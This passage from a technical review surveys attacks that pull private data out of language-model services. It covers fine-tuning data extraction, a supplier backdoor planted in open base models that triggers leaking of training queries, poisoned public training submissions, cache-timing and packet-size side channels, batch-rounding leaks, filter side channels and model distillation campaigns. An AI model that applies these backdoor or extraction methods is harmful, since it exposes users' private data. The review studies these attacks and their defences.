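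They then took 100 of the queries and gave the fine-tuned model the correct response up to each point. Its most likely next token was right 83% of the time. When the model writes a response on its own, though, one wrong token early on changes everything after it. For example, if a training response begins with program code and the model opens with "Here's", the rest of its answer will differ too.

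Their method tries to undo these early mistakes.

1. The attacker submits the known instruction and marks each token to which the fine-tuned model gave a low probability.
2. At each marked token, the attacker makes the model take its second choice and finish the answer. A base model continues from the same points, which gives a second set of answers for comparison.
3. The attacker keeps two of the fine-tuned model's answers. One is the most similar to the base model's answers, in case the model learned the pair only partly. The other is the least similar to the fine-tuned model's remaining answers, in case it learned the pair thoroughly.

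Using a base model loosely resembles differential power analysis, which subtracts one average from another to remove what they share and leave the small part that depends on the key. The match is not exact because one of the two answers the attacker keeps is the one closest to the reference. An older method, which Li and Wang used as a baseline, is closer to subtraction because it keeps the sequences that differ most from the original model's output, but its designers built it for secrets of only five tokens.

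Li and Wang masked random words or sentences, or condensed the text, so that the attacker had only 25%, 50% or 75% of the known half. On average, their method's similarity scores were 9.96% higher than those of plain querying and 5.73% higher than those of the older method. These are relative gains, not extra shares of the data recovered. The table shows BLEU scores for responses when the attacker had some of the instruction's sentences.

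| Share of sentences held | Code, plain query | Code, new method | Maths, plain query | Maths, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56.9 | 61.1 | 20.5 | 25.5 |
| 50% | 57.6 | 62.4 | 25.6 | 30.3 |
| 75% | 61.8 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 35.1 |
| All | 65.1 | 67.6 | 39.0 | 44.5 |

For maths, how much the attacker already has matters far more than the method. Recovering instructions from responses was harder still, because a response such as "42" fits many questions.

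The results are difficult to interpret for two reasons. First, Li and Wang compared attacks on the fine-tuned model with each other, not with a base model answering the same instructions. Any competent model will write fairly similar code for a detailed request, so the scores mix memorisation with ordinary ability. Second, replacing the true base model with an unrelated one barely changed the result (46.3 or 45.5 instead of 46.5 in a maths test). This helps an attacker, but it suggests that little of the gain comes from isolating what fine-tuning changed.

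The attack needs token probabilities. Li and Wang checked 14 companies that sell access to models and found that 13 documented an option to return these probabilities, while eight returned them in practice. They propose a defence in which the server raises the reported probability of the top token above the attacker's cutoff, so that no token looks uncertain. The most likely token stays the same, and in most settings a coding model's test scores changed by less than 3%. But the operator has to guess the cutoff, and an attacker can estimate the true probabilities by sampling the next token many times.

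### Personal details and the right baseline

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) use a more direct subtraction in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They added details about invented people to real medical and legal questions from Reddit, fine-tuned models on the resulting conversations, and tried to recover a person's details from their name.

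The attack lists candidate answers and scores each one twice, once after text about the person and once after neutral text that mentions only the type of detail. Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 5% in both cases, and gives Toledo 2% after the person's name but 0.1% after the neutral text. The difference in log-probability is zero for Chicago and about 3.0 for Toledo, so Toledo ranks first even though Chicago is more likely. The researchers skipped the neutral-text comparison for email addresses, which depend too much on the name for a neutral text to be useful.

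They also ran the attack on each model before fine-tuning. The table shows how often 50 guesses included the right detail from the medical data when the attacker knew only the name.

| Detail | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% | not tested | not tested |

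About half of Qwen's successes with email addresses would have happened without fine-tuning, because many addresses can be guessed from the person's name. Fifty guesses is also a generous limit; with five, the success rate for email was 4.6%, up from 2.5% before fine-tuning. An attacker who held a person's whole record with the details blacked out found the city within 50 guesses 22.6% of the time, up from 8.0% before fine-tuning.

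Furukawa and Oprea found that a widely used tool for removing personal details before training missed nearly half of the mentions of places. Cleaning the data also harmed the model. On tasks that needed personal details from the conversation, such as editing a letter, only 64.3% of answers from the model trained on cleaned medical data were free of leftover placeholders.

The evidence from real records is more mixed. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans that did not need to contain patients' names. They gave each model the text just before a name, plus the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B completed the name correctly 91 times, up from 25 before fine-tuning, but both totals covered only 15 distinct names. An eight-billion-weight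 model's count fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning. How often a name appeared in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often it leaked.

Later fine-tuning can also bring back older associations that a model no longer readily reveals. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small open models further on the models' own guesses, which raised the recovery rate for email addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points.

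Segal and colleagues' defence removes most of the shift that these attacks use. It takes two fine-tuned models and resets the relative scores of all but a few tokens to those of the base model. It then combines the two models by taking the lower of their scores for each token. In an example of this last step, a model that has memorised a record gives the next token a probability of 91%, the other model gives it 10%, and the combination gives it 15%. Segal and colleagues report no visible loss of quality, and they prove a limit on what an extraction attack can gain, under assumptions that held in their tests. The defence has to run three models for every token.

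### A channel planted by the model's supplier

The attackers so far rely on traces that ordinary fine-tuning leaves. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, consider a supplier who trains an open base model, before releasing it, to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user queries from its training data. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers it to the public. The supplier then sends the secret instruction through the public interface and recovers queries from the company's data.

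The backdoor works because many fine-tuning tools train the model to predict the user's queries as well as the responses. A fine-tuned model can therefore write plausible copies of its training queries, but a chat interface only has it write the assistant's side of a conversation. The backdoor makes the model write user queries there when it receives the secret instruction. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the words the model placed after "Please" when given this instruction with those it had learned for users' queries. The backdoor cut the distance between them from 0.61 to 0.11. This behaviour survived fine-tuning, so the output shifted from the supplier's old queries to the company's new ones.

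In a realistic test, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries word for word. The secret instruction also specifies the query's opening word, so the supplier has to guess common ones. When the supplier knew every opening word in the data, recovery reached 94.9%. In one comparison on a seven-billion-weight model, the same request recovered 39.6% of the queries with the backdoor and 9.1% without it.

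Li and Wang's attacker starts with part of each record and improves a rough reconstruction, whereas Zhang and colleagues' supplier starts with no records and can get a whole query from a single answer. Noise matters little for the supplier, which mainly has to keep sampling until most of the queries have appeared. If each answer were one of the 5,000 queries chosen at random, about 7,200 answers would recover 76.3% of them. The real attack drew 2,000 answers for each opening word, because many answers were repeats or inexact.

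A company could look for the backdoor by asking the model, in ordinary words, for its training queries. This partly worked when the secret instruction was an ordinary sentence, but failed when it was a meaningless string. Longer fine-tuning could strengthen the leak. Differential privacy reduced it, but also substantially reduced the model's quality.

The high recovery rates do not hold for all data. In a second paper, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tried the backdoor on specialised maths and coding questions with four models. It recovered between 0.2% and 4.5% of the questions almost word for word. Ordinary fine-tuning without a backdoor leaked 1.2% to 2.4%, and it leaked less than the backdoor in only four of the eight cases. The questions were more specialised than those in the original tests, and the researchers allowed only about 40,000 answers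 per model by default, so either difference may explain the gap.

One attack needs no control over the base model. It targets companies that fine-tune on examples submitted by the public. The attacker submits ordinary questions and answers, plus exchanges in which a user asks for a question on some topic and the reply is one of those questions. This teaches the model to answer such requests with training questions, including other people's. In the most affected case, 50 submissions among about 5,000 records raised the share of questions recovered near-verbatim from 2.38% (about 120) to 8.84% (about 445). The gain was much smaller for some other models. The best filter tested caught 39% of the planted records.

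Companies can reduce the leak by training only on the responses. In Furukawa and Oprea's tests, this lowered the recovery of questions, but the planted contributions still increased recovery in most cases.

### What remains untested on commercial services

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that work on extracting fine-tuning data often assumes the weights are public both before and after fine-tuning. The test on Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception, but it covered only invented people and two types of detail. It also relied on the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens, which Google's newer models do not return. None of these studies attacked a commercially fine-tuned model through text alone or tried to recover a real customer's data.

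The supplier's backdoor is a smaller concern on such services, because customers already give the supplier their training data. It matters more to organisations that download an open model to keep their data private. Planted contributions could in principle work on either kind of system, but Furukawa and Oprea tested them only on open models.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and told developers on 7 May 2026 that availability would change. Existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft, by contrast, has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for its current customers, according to a post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). OpenAI's deadline does not affect models that customers have already trained,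 which will keep answering queries until OpenAI retires their base models.

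## Timing, packet sizes, caches and filters in deployed services

The attacks on language models described so far use the words or probabilities that a model returns. A commercial service also stores recent prompts, speeds up generation, sends answers across a network and filters text, and each of these steps can leak information. Often the leaked information comes from another customer's private conversation.

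### Prompt caches

When a model reads a prompt, it computes internal vectors for every token, and many services keep these vectors for a while. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses them, and the first token of the answer arrives sooner. When all customers share one cache, anyone who sends a guessed prompt and gets an unusually fast reply learns that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

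Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 live services for prompt caching in September and October 2024 by comparing two groups of response times.

1. For the first group, one account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and the researchers time its first token.
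2. For the second group, they time a new random prompt. It can't benefit from the cache, because the chance that two random prompts share even their first 15 letters is below 10⁻²⁵.
3. They collect 250 times for each group in random order, with new letters every time.

If the service has no shared cache, both groups of response times come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues checked this with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each group's replies that have arrived by each moment and finds the first group's largest lead over the second, D. Suppose the largest lead occurs at 300 milliseconds, when 60% of the first group's replies have arrived and 30% of the second's, so D is 0.30. With 250 response times per group, the probability of a lead at least this large by chance is about e^(−250D²), or 1.7 in ten billion.

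They set the false-positive rate at one in 100 million, which requires a lead of about 27 percentage points. When they tried several versions of a test on one service, they divided the permitted rate by the number of versions, which raises the required lead to about 28 points. A thousand such tests on services without caches would have about a one in 100,000 chance of producing any false alarm.

The audit tested for caching within one account, then between colleagues in one organisation, then between unrelated customers. It found caching at eight of the 17 providers and sharing between unrelated customers at seven, including OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Perplexity. At OpenAI and Azure, only an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search, shared its cache between unrelated customers. Detecting this required sending the first prompt 25 times, probably because each request went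 to one of several servers at random. At three of the other five providers, sending it once was enough. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared caches only within an organisation, as documented.

Finding no timing difference is weaker evidence about caching than finding one. The audit found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though the service reported that it had reused cached prompts.

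Determining whether one particular prompt was in the cache is harder than showing that a cache exists. An attacker who accepted only the fastest replies as hits would rarely be wrong but would miss many real hits. Detection also fell towards chance as prompts became much shorter than 1,000 tokens.

### Why the audit did not recover prompts

Gu and colleagues could not get token-by-token prompt extraction to work. In principle, an attacker could try every possible next token and keep the one that gives a faster reply. But one extra cached token changed the response time too little for the researchers to detect reliably, and a single wrong token makes every later guess fail because the cache matches only exact prefixes.

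Averaging repeated measurements, the usual remedy for a weak signal, also fails here, because sending a guess puts it in the cache. A fast second reply may then come from the attacker's own first attempt. An earlier attack by Song and colleagues avoided the problem by clearing the cache between measurements, which an outsider usually can't do. Even on a local machine without network delays, it needed more than 200 measurements per token. *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues reconstructed other users' prompts in 2025 from shared caches in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models.

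The cache hits also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model computes each token's vectors without using later tokens, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A server can reuse the beginning of a prompt with a new ending only if the model works this way.

Giving each user a separate cache stops leaks between customers and should keep most of the speed benefit, since strangers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. It does not hide the model's design, because one account can run the timing test alone. A provider could also delay cached replies to match uncached ones, which would save computing but not make replies faster. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI had stopped sharing caches between customers by the time the paper came out.

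### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length, so an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can see the length of each message a chat service sends a customer. These services usually send an answer as the model writes it, often one token at a time. If each message repeats the answer so far and three successive messages are 100, 105 and 114 bytes long, the second token has five characters and the third has nine.

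A list of token lengths fits an enormous number of sentences. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to guess a likely sentence from the lengths, much as prompt inverters guess a likely prompt from a model's outputs. They trained it on about 550,000 public ChatGPT answers and tested the attack on 10,000 others. Each reconstruction needed only one observed answer.

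| What the attack recovered | Opening sentence | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| The topic, by a similarity score above 0.5 | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Nearly the same meaning (score above 0.9) | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| The exact text | 13.8% | 0.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses, but that figure covers only opening sentences, which are full of stock phrases. The standard for recovering a topic was also generous. In one counted success, the original response described certain foods as helping with mental focus and productivity, while the reconstruction described them as helping with weight loss and inflammation.

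On live traffic, the attack identified the topic of 36% to 38% of opening sentences on the ChatGPT website and 30% to 41% on Microsoft's Copilot. On OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, the figure was 18%. Of the 16 services that Weiss and colleagues examined, 11 were vulnerable, three were possibly vulnerable, and two, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, were not. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, began adding a random amount of padding to each token.

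### Speed that depends on the text

Speculative decoding makes a model faster by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in one step. The large model accepts the draft up to the first token it rejects, and replaces that token with its own. If drafting and checking five tokens takes 60 milliseconds, the user gets five tokens in that time when the whole draft is right, but only one when the first token is wrong. Predictable text therefore arrives in bursts, and an eavesdropper can observe the timing.

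In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found evidence that OpenAI's live models used methods that answer easy requests faster. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests at the same speed. The preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests about 10% faster than hard ones, and the April 2024 release answered them twice as fast.

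They then trained a classifier on 500 timed answers to two known requests, one for the first 50 numbers and one for 50 random numbers. Given the timing of a single new answer, it identified the request 94.7% of the time on GPT-3.5. On Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was only 60% at first because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. It rose to 100% after the researchers used packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held.

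Choosing between two known requests is much easier than recognising an unknown conversation. In a more realistic test on the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr distinguished medical from programming questions about 80% of the time and identified a story's language from ten options about 49% of the time. A timing classifier for GPT-3.5 fell to chance after about a month, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Total response time can also leak information, since longer answers take longer. *Time Will Tell* (2024) reports that an attack using response time to infer private details of a request succeeded 74.7% of the time on GPT-4o over the internet.

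The evidence from research prototypes is stronger. In tests on open-source versions of these speed-ups, Carlini and Nasr identified whether a conversation was about medicine or programming with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy after ten messages. Accuracy increased as the conversation continued.

They also considered an attacker who can make the victim's software send the same hidden prompt repeatedly with different endings, but can see only the timing of the replies. A hundred replies were enough for this attacker to identify which of 1,000 prompts the victim was using, and 20 were enough without network delays. Identifying one of 1,000 prompts takes about 10 bits, so each of those 20 replies supplied about half a bit on average.

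To recover a secret number from the prompt, the attacker asks yes-or-no questions that the large model answers correctly and the small one gets wrong, so that a "yes" delays the next token. After automated rewording, one such question revealed, 97.2% of the time, whether a guess at the first digit was right. The attacker can then test guesses for the other digits one at a time. The researchers did not try this attack on a live service.

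Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes, which are less affected by network delays than timing is. A step in which the draft succeeds produces a larger packet. They recorded the packets for each of 50 medical questions up to 30 times. At a low temperature, the attack then identified which question a user had asked in 77.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of speculative decoding. The lowest accuracy came from a remote server running vLLM. At a temperature of 1, which makes answers vary more, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, against 2% for guessing. When users reworded the questions, accuracy was 20% to 40%.

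One system Wei and colleagues tested drafts tokens by looking up text in a private store. A user can tell which phrases the store contains by watching which tokens arrive together, and the researchers extracted more than 25 tokens of the stored text per second this way.

### One sensitive topic among 28 models

The broadest test on live services is *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), in which two Microsoft researchers trained classifiers to detect a single topic, the legality of money laundering, in encrypted traffic from 28 hosted models. For each model they collected 100 answers to each of 100 versions of the question, plus answers to 11,716 unrelated questions. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for perfect recognition and about 50% for guessing.

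In McDonald and Bar Or's results table, 13 of the 28 models score 98% or more, though the figure in the paper's text is 17. Packet sizes alone were enough for most of them. Carlini and Nasr wrote in 2024 that all services had fixed the leak of token lengths, but McDonald and Bar Or's results suggest that many still sent tokens one at a time without effective padding.

An eavesdropper looking for a rare topic also has to avoid false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well an attacker could do if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they reported that the attacker could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms (100% precision).

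This claim rests on a small sample. Judging by the other numbers in McDonald and Bar Or's table, the test set had about 2,300 unrelated questions, none of which set off a false alarm. A single false alarm would have meant a rate of about four per 10,000 conversations, and precision would have dropped from 100% to about 4.5% for an attacker who finds 20% of the conversations on the target topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the extrapolation. But they also found that more training data improved the attack, and an eavesdropper who watches the same person repeatedly could combine the evidence.

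### Padding, grouping and dummy packets

The tests of countermeasures used either live traffic or recordings of it, except those by Wei and colleagues, which used their research systems.

| Countermeasure | Attack | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Topic recognition, GPT-4o mini | Score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Five tokens per message | Topic recognition, GPT-4o mini | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
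| Dummy packets | Topic recognition, GPT-4o mini | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Grouping tokens from several steps | Speculation patterns | Accuracy fell by up to 50% | Some delay |
| Random padding | Speculation patterns | Accuracy fell by 70% | Up to 8.7 times the data |
| Padding to a fixed size | Speculation patterns | Accuracy fell by 98% | 230 times the data |

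McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for the summary because their countermeasures worked less well on it. On most other models they tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. But the attack's results varied among live services that already grouped tokens. It still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 83.5% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55.

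Random padding averages out over a long answer. If the number of bytes added to each token has a standard deviation of 9, the padding hides the length of any one token, but the average padding over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of only about 0.45 bytes. Padding should therefore protect the wording much better than the topic. McDonald and Bar Or think the risk that remains after padding is probably too small to matter in practice with current methods.

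Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a constant rate, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. Sending a message every 80 milliseconds adds less than 10% to the traffic and delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. This completely hides the timing, but an operator would also have to make every message the same size to hide token lengths.

OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. By November, some other providers had declined to act and others had not replied. McDonald and Bar Or collected their main results before these fixes, so the scores do not describe the current services.

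### Requests that share a batch

Servers process requests from several customers together in a batch to make full use of their chips. Many also save memory and time by rounding the model's internal numbers, which is called quantisation. The size of the rounding steps may depend on the largest and smallest numbers present. If the server picks one step size for the whole batch, one customer's text changes how it rounds another's numbers.

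Suppose the server divides the range of values in a batch into 255 steps, and the attacker's request contains the number 1.06. If the values run from 0 to 10, the server rounds that number to 1.059. If the other customer's text raises the maximum to 20, the server rounds it to 1.098. This difference affects the probabilities that the attacker receives.

Foerster and colleagues used them to recover between 99.6% and 100% of the tokens in another user's text, one token at a time. The only output the attacker needs is the log-probability of the top token in their own answer, which they compare with the results for candidate tokens. The researchers tested the attack on research systems with two requests per batch. The attacker also has to know the model and stay in the victim's batch, and small numerical differences between chips could hide the signal. Nobody has shown the attack on a live service,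 and the strongest models from OpenAI and Google now mostly withhold log-probabilities.

Computing a separate step size for each token removes the leak and often makes the model faster and more accurate. Most language model servers already do this in their 8-bit integer modes. When Foerster and colleagues checked, vLLM still used a single step size by default in one 8-bit floating-point mode, and SGLang offered a single step size as an option.

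Apart from the effects of rounding, requests in a batch can also affect each other in mixture-of-experts models, which divide each batch's tokens among several sub-networks. The requests compete for places in these sub-networks. Foerster and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Yona and colleagues in which an attacker in the same batch as a victim could use this competition to steal the victim's prompt.

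### Filters that confirm a guess

Some services block answers that copy their training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a filter can reveal whether a passage was in that data. If the service prints a passage while an exact filter is on, the passage was not in the data, but if the filter stops a passage the model would otherwise have printed, the passage was in the data.

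They tried this on GitHub Copilot, a live coding assistant, using code that programmers had added to a popular project at known dates. With its filter on, Copilot could print all the code added after October 2021, so its training data probably ended then. Some older code also got through, possibly because the filter matched text only approximately.

In a simulation with the open model GPT-Neo, researchers added 1,000 private encryption keys to the filter's list of blocked text. The model had never trained on these keys. The attacker knew only the standard header of a key file. They guessed the next token and prompted the model so strongly to print it that only the filter was likely to stop it. A blocked guess was almost certainly correct, so the attacker could check each small piece of a key separately, as in power analysis. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, with around 340,000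 queries for each.

### De-duplication and logs of past queries

Developers often remove repeated examples before training, because models memorise repeated text more easily. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that removing them can expose individual examples when an attacker can add to the training data. Suppose the developer deletes every copy of any repeated image, and the attacker submits a copy of a target image with a wrong label. If the target is in the dataset, the developer deletes both, and the finished model shows no sign of having learned the wrong label.

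On small image classifiers, this attack identified 98% of the targets that were in the data, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. LiRA, a likelihood-ratio membership inference attack, identified 2.7%. If the developer keeps one copy of each repeated image, the attacker can plant eight images that resemble the target but not one another. This version identified 90.4%.

De-duplication can also break the guarantee of differential privacy. Its parameter, ε, limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any outcome, roughly to a factor of e^ε. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one image, so that the image's presence determined whether de-duplication removed the copies. The training method guaranteed an ε of 1, a factor of about 2.7, but they measured a leak of at least 7.5, a factor of about 1,800. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered only the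 dataset left after de-duplication. They still recommend removing duplicates, because leaving them in is worse for privacy.

A security filter can leak other customers' queries in the same way. One proposed defence for image classifiers stores every customer's uploads and rejects any new image that closely resembles an earlier one, since attackers often send many slightly altered copies of an image. An attacker can therefore find out whether someone else has uploaded an image by submitting it just once. In a test with 1,000 uploaded images and 1,000 others, Debenedetti and colleagues told them apart without a mistake. Keeping a separate log for each account would stop the leak, but an attacker could then evade the defence by spreading queries over several accounts.

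## Copying a model's abilities from millions of answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without having its weights, by training another model on enough of the original's answers. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

A copy can resemble the original model in its accuracy, its fidelity or its weights. Accuracy is how well the copy does the task, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including the wrong ones. A copy with the same weights also matches the original in accuracy and fidelity. Suppose the original gets eight of ten questions right. A copy that also gets eight right, but misses a different two, is equally accurate yet agrees with the original on only six. A copy that repeats both of the original's mistakes and adds one of its own gets seven right but agrees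 on nine. A competitor building a product would prefer the first copy, while someone who wants to predict the original's behavior would prefer the second.

### From equations to imitation

An attacker can recover a simple model exactly from its answers. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed this in 2016 in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, using services that Amazon and BigML sold to the public. Logistic regression, a common type of model, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Anyone can reverse the conversion, so every probability the service returns gives one linear equation in the weights and the constant. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, so 101 well-chosen queries recover it.

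Nobody can recover all the weights of a large language model from its answers, because it has billions of weights and mostly returns text. But a distiller doesn't need the original weights, since many different sets of weights produce similar abilities. The distiller also starts with a model that already handles language well, so the answers only have to teach it what it lacks.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT, but on targeted tests the copies closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training data didn't heavily cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style much more than its knowledge.

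Later work trained students on worked solutions, which show each step, instead of bare answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1. A student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American maths competition, while the same base model, trained by trial and error without R1's solutions, solved 47.0%. This is consistent with the 2023 finding, since the training examples covered the kind of task on the test. DeepSeek also had R1's full reasoning, which commercial services usually hide or summarise.

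A strong model can also grade a student model's answers. The student attempts a problem several times, the strong model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the better ones. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it isn't limited to imitating the strong model's wording.

### A copied judge

Because grading is so useful for training, the grader is also worth copying. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a small model could match a commercial model acting as a judge. They had GPT-5.4 score answers to everyday instructions from 1 to 10, then trained a copy with 1.7 billion weights on the scores. Scores for two answers also show which one the judge prefers, and scores for three give a ranking, so the copy learned to compare and rank answers without further queries. The tests measured only fidelity, meaning how often the copy agreed with GPT-5.4,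 whether or not GPT-5.4 was right.

| Scores collected | Copy's score within one point | Copy prefers the same answer of two |
|---|---|---|
| About 300 | About 50% | Over 70% |
| 600 | 59% | 77% |

Agreement kept rising up to the largest budget tested, about twenty times the smallest. Choosing the questions carefully helped somewhat. At 600 scores, choosing them at random from the same pool lowered agreement on preferences by about one percentage point on one dataset and four on another.

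Six hundred scores of at most 3.3 bits each carry no more than about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, which is far too little to describe even a small neural network. The copy must have had most of what it needed to judge answers before it was trained on any scores. This explains why a larger copy does better without more queries.

| Weights in the copy | Score within one point | Same preference | Same ranking of three |
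|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50% | 80% | 53% |
| 1.7 billion | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| 8 billion | 69% | 88% | 71% |
| 32 billion | 73% | 90% | 78% |

The largest copy's agreement with the original is close to the highest that can be measured, because the original judges are not fully consistent themselves. When Sun and colleagues asked them to compare two answers directly, their choices matched their own separate scores only 88.7% of the time on average. Some of the agreement also doesn't come from copying, because any two competent judges will often prefer the same answer. A 32-billion-weight model may agree with GPT-5.4 more often than a smaller model partly because it was a better judge to begin with.

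### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

Three American companies reported large-scale distillation of their models within two weeks of each other. On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Google's Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows to users only as a summary. The range of questions suggested to Google that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name a company behind the campaign, but attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private firms around the world.

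On the same day, OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work and of using new, disguised methods to evade OpenAI's defences. OpenAI also told the committee that most of the hostile activity it saw came from China (Caixin Global, 2026).

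The most detailed report was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of nearly 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
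| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, uncontroversial rewordings of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and a match with its public product plans |

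DeepSeek used both techniques described above. Some requests had Claude reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers against a list of criteria. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic published none of the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check its attributions.

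### Larger numbers and official accusations

Anthropic's figures for later months were much higher. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity up to August, lists distillation among seven types of misuse. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the totals for five companies. These totals cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

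| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On an average day in those two weeks in July, the accounts Anthropic linked to DeepSeek sent more than five times as many requests as in the whole campaign reported in February.

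In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China and other foreign actors of distillation campaigns, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, the United States threatened investigations and sanctions. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that they had probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also called on American companies to improve detection and share information. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to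 *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed reported on them. DeepSeek had addressed the older suspicion about R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, saying that it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

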